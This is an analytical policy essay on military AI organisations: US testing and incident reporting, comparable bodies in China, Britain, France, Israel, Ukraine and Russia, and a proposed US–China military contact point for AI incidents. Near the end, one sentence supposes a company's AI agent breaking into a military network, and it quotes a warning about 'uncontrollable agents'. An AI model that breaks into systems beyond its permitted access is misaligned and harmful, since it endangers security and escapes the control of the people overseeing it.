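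Simulation can supply some of the missing trials, and so can a separate team that looks for the conditions in which a system fails. Both need people who gain nothing from a quick approval. Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983 because the services had often judged their own weapons too leniently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to fewer than 50 staff, about half its earlier size. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires senior officials to review most of them before use, but those officials depend on testers for their results.

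Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Michael is designing the system through which companies will report their failures, while overseeing the Pentagon's AI office and commissioning Project Meridian. The task force presumably chose him because he knows the technology and can reach the companies. But a company hoping for a defence contract would be reporting its mistakes to a senior official of its prospective customer. The process, as its leaders have described it, is also for AI developers, so it may not cover an accident with a drone the military operates, or an intelligence report like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo.

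Section 917 is the only proposal that would put testing into law. A robotic command with authority over operational tests could refuse equipment that a service or manufacturer was pushing, but it could also approve its own favourite projects. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the independent test office to review the results before the command buys in quantity, and by restoring enough of the office's staff to do so.

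## Military AI bodies in other countries, and their effect on talks

Few governments have planned anything as ambitious as Autonomous Warfare Command. Britain, France and Israel have technical offices without troops, and China has a support force that runs its military's networks. Ukraine and Russia have drone forces that fight, but they built them during a war.

| Body | Kind | Founded | Size or budget | Safety duty |
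|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI Centre (Britain) | Technical office | 2022 | No separate public figure | Gives advice; ministry-wide rules bind the users |
| Ministerial Agency for Defence AI (France) | Technical office | May 2024 | About €300 million a year, with about 300 staff planned for 2026 | Works under a national policy against fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| AI and Autonomy Administration (Israel) | Technical office | January 2025 | No public figure | None made public |
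| Information Support Force (China) | Support force | April 2024 | No public figure | Protects networks; no public duty to test AI |
| Unmanned Systems Forces (Ukraine) | Fighting command | 2024 | About 2% of the armed forces, according to its commander | None made public |
| Unmanned Systems Forces (Russia) | Fighting command | 2025 | About 80,000 people in early 2026, by a Ukrainian estimate | None made public |

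### The technical offices

Britain's Ministry of Defence opened the Defence AI Centre in the same year it published its first defence AI strategy. The centre helps the army, navy and air force find uses for AI and gives them shared tools and advice. Newer bodies now do some of the same work, including UK Defence Innovation, which grew out of a 2025 defence review. It started that July with £400 million a year and was due to be fully running by July 2026. Britain's main safety rule, a November 2024 directive known as JSP 936, applies to the whole ministry and requires each major part of it to appoint a senior officer who answers for that part's use of AI.

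The French agency, AMIAD, does more of the engineering itself. It reports directly to the armed forces minister, has sites in Brittany and near Paris, and runs a supercomputer for classified work. It also oversees the ministry's framework agreement with the French developer Mistral AI, announced in January 2026.

Israel put its new AI administration inside the defence ministry's research directorate, to develop AI and autonomous systems for all branches of the military. But the Israeli AI tools that outsiders have argued about most are those that suggested targets in Gaza. These came from an intelligence unit, Unit 8200, according to the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972, so an AI office would have been the wrong place for a foreign official to ask about them.

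### China's Information Support Force

On 19 April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and information work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA) since late 2015. Waidelich and deGategno (2024), in *PLA Update*, a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA, pointed out that this was the second major restructuring of these units in less than a decade. The old force's space and cyber departments became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and the Information Support Force was new. China now has four services and four smaller "arms", according to CGTN's *China calls Information Support Force 'brand-new strategic arm' of PLA* (2024).

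In *The PLA's New Information Support Force*, written for a US Air Force research institute, Brendan Mulvaney thought the new force was probably the old Information Communications Base, which ran and defended the PLA's networks. The force reports directly to the Central Military Commission, the party body through which Xi commands the armed forces. Mulvaney expected it to rank one step below the services and the five theatre commands, which each direct operations in one region.

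The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), from an Indian think tank, offers several reasons for the breakup of the Strategic Support Force. Beijing had created the force to make space, cyber and information specialists share people and methods, but they kept working separately. Corruption may also have played a part, since the force's last commander had disappeared from public view. Direct control removes one layer of officers between Xi and the contracts. The study calls the merger a failed experiment, which is a bad sign for American hopes that one headquarters can end the rivalry over drones.

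The force's daily work in 2026 seems to be mainly providing digital infrastructure, not fighting with robots. *锻造可靠高效的“数智新军”* (2026), a report in the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, describes a base that supplies computing power, collects data and is building a shared cloud platform for all the services. Other units resisted. One delayed because it feared that changes to its network connections would cause faults, and the base spent three months on a solution. An officer in another unit asked why the base was taking over his unit's resources.

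PLA Daily's *在数智云端“铺路架桥”* (2026) describes an exercise in which a link was down for more than 20 minutes before anyone noticed, although each station had passed its own tests. The newspaper publishes these stories to show problems the force has overcome, so its claims of success deserve less trust than its admissions of problems. In PLA Daily's *变“被动储能”为“主动赋能”* (2026), an engineer with the force described it in November as a provider of data services.

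The force is therefore not China's equivalent of an AI command. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says the force oversees networks and provides communications, while the Cyberspace Force conducts cyber and electronic warfare. Chinese military AI is spread much more widely. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA wanted AI in every domain, including tools to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data.

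### The drone forces of Ukraine and Russia

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024. They are a separate branch of the armed forces that also plans and carries out attacks, combining jobs that the United States divides between services and combatant commands. Robert Brovdi, who took command in June 2025, has said that they make about a third of Ukraine's confirmed hits with about 2% of its military personnel. Brovdi has an interest in making his forces look effective, and other units probably found many of the targets.

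Russia's defence minister announced plans for a similar branch in December 2024, and a senior officer said in November 2025 that it had been set up. The branch drew on the experience of Rubicon, a centre that tests drone tactics, trains crews and fights. Ukraine's commander-in-chief put the force at 80,000 troops and said Russia planned to roughly double it during 2026.

Neither force is really an AI organisation, since people steer most of the drones. The two countries' matching drone forces have not led to any agreement about drones, but the countries are at war, which makes them a very unfair test of whether matching organisations help.

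### Do such bodies make agreement easier?

Dedicated military AI bodies are said to help talks because such a body might give a rival country someone to call, employ people who can explain an incident, and make the whole military follow one testing standard.

A known counterpart helps only if it controls the systems in question and has permission to answer. The navies under the 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement met both conditions, because the admirals who attended the yearly reviews could change how their own ships behaved. Cyber forces have a worse record. Before Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel visited Beijing in April 2014, the Pentagon briefed Chinese military leaders on its doctrine for using cyber weapons, hoping for a similar briefing in return, but it did not get one. The next month the United States charged five officers from a Chinese military hacking unit, and China suspended the two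 governments' cyber working group. Each side had identifiable cyber organisations by then, but knowing which Chinese unit was at work had mainly helped American prosecutors.

Technical staff can explain an incident if they can get the records and are allowed to share them. In an encouraging example from autumn 2025, China's space agency warned NASA that two satellites might collide and offered to move its own, which a NASA official said was a first. The exchange worked even though American law has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011. But both agencies are civilian, either could check the orbits, and the warning revealed very little. The records of an AI failure would reveal more, but military engineers might still be allowed to describe a drone's position, speed and remaining fuel, which are often what the other side needs most urgently.

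The argument about testing standards assumes that the body can stop a service from using a system that fails its tests. China's force has the backing of the Central Military Commission, but it still needed months to persuade one unit to change its network connections. Britain wrote rules for its whole ministry without creating a command. A foreign government would also need some way to know that the standard was followed in practice. Otherwise, a single standard across the American military would make Americans safer without reassuring Beijing.

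The first of the three seems the most useful for an incident channel. But it requires an office that can reach every service quickly, though that office doesn't need to own any drones.

### Do they make agreement harder?

Critics reply that rivals will see a new command as a sign that a race has begun. This assumes that rivals respond to the organisation itself rather than to the weapons and budgets that come with it.

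The order of events does not fit this well. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi told senior party officials in July 2026 to expand the military use of unmanned technology and gradually build an "intelligent military system". That was two months before Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, and the PLA's tenders for AI came even earlier. In space, China set up the Strategic Support Force four years before the United States created the Space Force.

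China's public reactions also suggest that how the US military organises its AI work matters less than how it acts. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reported the announcement without criticism, though it repeated a Wall Street Journal figure of $74 billion requested for drones and defences against them, which would triple spending. The Chinese defence ministry had been much harsher in March, when the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of companies' AI models. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" could lead to a world like that of the film *The Terminator*, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026).

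Beijing objected to the Space Force itself in 2019. *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (Baptista, 2026) reports that it was still raising the subject of American space weapons in September 2026, when Washington acknowledged having some in orbit. A new military body can therefore draw a protest, but the weapons probably do more to shape a rival's plans. A four-star command could still help Chinese generals argue for funding, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear that argument.

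Governments try to make their forces seem less threatening by describing them as peaceful, as China's defence ministry did for the Aerospace Force in 2024. On 6 December 2026 the Chinese air force hosted representatives of more than 30 countries at a seminar on unmanned technology and said it wanted that technology to develop peacefully, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026). Such meetings let officers get to know each other, but a rival has little reason to trust these assurances.

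Another worry is that a new body will lobby against limits on its own work. The history of US Cyber Command is some evidence for this. It became a full combatant command in May 2018, and later that year Trump signed a directive that made it easier for the military to carry out cyber operations. The command needed that freedom for its strategy of constantly confronting opponents in their own networks. But the White House also wanted a more aggressive policy, so the command may not have changed the outcome.

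The history of space commands shows, however, that a military body can support a limit that protects its own equipment, though its support may not persuade rivals. In April 2022, less than three years after creating the Space Force, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. American space commanders had condemned a Russian test the previous November because the debris threatened everyone's satellites, including American ones. In December 2022, 155 countries backed a United Nations resolution calling for the same restraint, but China and Russia voted against it.

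Autonomous Warfare Command would have less reason to support limits of this kind. Its drones are meant to be cheap enough to lose, whereas a military satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and may take years to replace. The command might want rules that stop unmanned boats from colliding, but probably not rules that slow their decisions.

Secrecy is harder to judge, but how much a government reveals seems to depend more on its habits than on the kind of body it creates. The White House, not Cyber Command, withheld the 2018 cyber directive from Congress for more than a year. Israel has disclosed very little about a technical office that commands no one. The PLA's newspaper describes the failures of the PLA's support force in some detail, but gives no budget or headcount.

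A more specific danger arises when the people who run attacks would also have to explain accidents. Takshashila warns that concentrating offensive cyber and electronic warfare may raise the risk of unintended escalation, and that China will have to separate peacetime work carefully from wartime work. A cyber officer who says an intrusion was a software error is less believable than a network engineer who says the same, even if both are telling the truth.

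There are too few cases to establish either claim firmly. They give Washington little reason to create or abandon a command for the sake of diplomacy.

### Three American offices and their Chinese counterparts

The United States has divided the subjects that matter to Beijing among several officials. Bessent is responsible for the dialogue, Clayton for the work on company incidents, and Hegseth for the weapons. They do not report to one another, and their common superior is Trump.

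| Subject | American lead | Nearest Chinese counterpart | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Treasury | Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the Commerce Ministry | Neither side commands any forces |
| Incidents at companies | Super Intelligence Force, with Michael designing the reports | Cyberspace Administration of China | An intelligence chief would face an internet regulator and censor |
| Rules for military AI | Defense secretary | Central Military Commission | China's defence minister has less power than the title suggests |
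| Drones and robots | Autonomous Warfare Command, from October 2027 | No single body; the services and theatre commands | China may have no one of matching rank and duties |
| Military networks | Defense Information Systems Agency | Information Support Force | Neither decides how others use weapons |

The dialogue between Bessent and He Lifeng is the best match. The two men know each other and have so far discussed only civilian subjects. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes Bessent naming "uncontrollable agents" and non-state actors as dangers the two sides should discuss. Bessent did not name military systems.

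Bessent announced the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. If Hegseth later interpreted it more narrowly, Chinese officers would not know whether to believe the Treasury or the Pentagon. He Lifeng could not settle how China's military would interpret it either, because a vice-premier does not command the PLA.

Suppose an American unmanned boat loses contact with its operators and heads for a Chinese naval base. The US Navy would know first. If the only AI channel ran through the Treasury, the Navy would have to tell the Pentagon, the Pentagon would tell the Treasury, and the Treasury would tell He's office. That office would have to find someone at the Central Military Commission, which would then alert the base. If each of these five transfers took an hour, a boat travelling at 20 knots would cover 100 nautical miles before the warning reached the base.

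The obvious alternative is a direct military link, but it is hard to say who should answer it in China. The defence minister meets foreign counterparts, but when Dong Jun took the post in December 2023, he did not get the minister's usual seat on the Central Military Commission. According to the Pentagon's report, this may reflect a smaller role for the minister.

The chief of the Joint Staff Department, which helps the commission run operations, would be more useful. General Liu Zhenli held that post when he spoke to the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in December 2023. In January 2026 Beijing announced that it was investigating Liu and the commission's senior vice chairman. The Joint Staff post was still vacant in August, according to Jaehwan Lim's *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026).

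The commission's Office for International Military Cooperation already runs most contacts with the Pentagon. It knows the procedures, but it would have to ask others what a drone was doing. Theatre commanders control forces directly and have some experience of talking to Americans. In September 2024 the head of China's Southern Theatre Command held a video call with the American commander for the Indo-Pacific. Global Times reported that in 2026 the Eastern Theatre commander, Yang Zhibin, led a delegation to a conference of defence chiefs in Canada, where it also met Americans. But each commander can speak for only one region, and a lost drone could cross into another.

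The remaining candidate, the Information Support Force, could help trace a network fault, but it ranks too low to question the theatre commands and has no clear authority over their weapons.

### What a shared military contact point would need

An operations centre would make a better contact point than any of the new bodies, because it has staff on duty all night and can reach every service. The American contact could be the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, and the Chinese contact could be the Joint Staff Department's equivalent. Neither side would have to wait for Autonomous Warfare Command to open, and China would not have to create a matching command.

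The duty officers would need standing permission to do simple tasks, such as confirming that a message has arrived and saying whether a system is still under control. Without that permission, a faster line would get the message to them sooner, but they would be afraid to answer. China's military ignored a call request from the American chairman in late 2024 and turned down a meeting with the defense secretary that November. The Pentagon concludes in its report that Beijing uses such contacts to reward or punish American behaviour. Beijing might be less inclined to block a duty officer's reply, though it still could.

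Each duty officer would need support from someone who understands the system and can get its records. For an American drone, that person might work for the Navy, the Army or a manufacturer, so the Pentagon would need a rule requiring all of them to answer the centre's questions immediately. The PLA would need the same rule for its services, and its difficulties with shared networks suggest that this could take some effort.

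The two militaries would also have to agree on what a few words mean. An American officer might call a drone "autonomous" because it can steer itself, while a Chinese officer might take the word to mean that it can choose whom to attack. In June 2024 the two defence establishments held the first meeting of a working group on terms and translations, which could draft a shared list of definitions. About 20 terms, with an example for each, would probably be enough at first.

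Some incidents could concern both the military channel and the civilian incident channel. For example, a company's AI agent could break into a military network, or a military drone could endanger a cargo ship. Officials should not have to work out during an emergency which channel to use, so each side could agree to forward any misdirected message to the right office and tell the sender that it had done so. The civilian and military offices would need to practise this together, which would also show whether the Treasury and the Pentagon understood the presidents' promises in the same way.

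The militaries could negotiate all this in their working group on crisis communication, though Global Times' account of its November meeting does not mention AI. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and the Pentagon's report promised a wider range of contacts with the PLA. Experts have begun to discuss the issues unofficially. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security.

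The working group could sensibly start with unmanned boats and aircraft, since the US and Chinese navies already review dangerous encounters every year. The two sides could agree on what an operator should tell the other side after losing control of a vessel, then send a test message each month. If China's duty officers stopped acknowledging the tests during a dispute over Taiwan, the United States would at least learn this before it had a real emergency to report.
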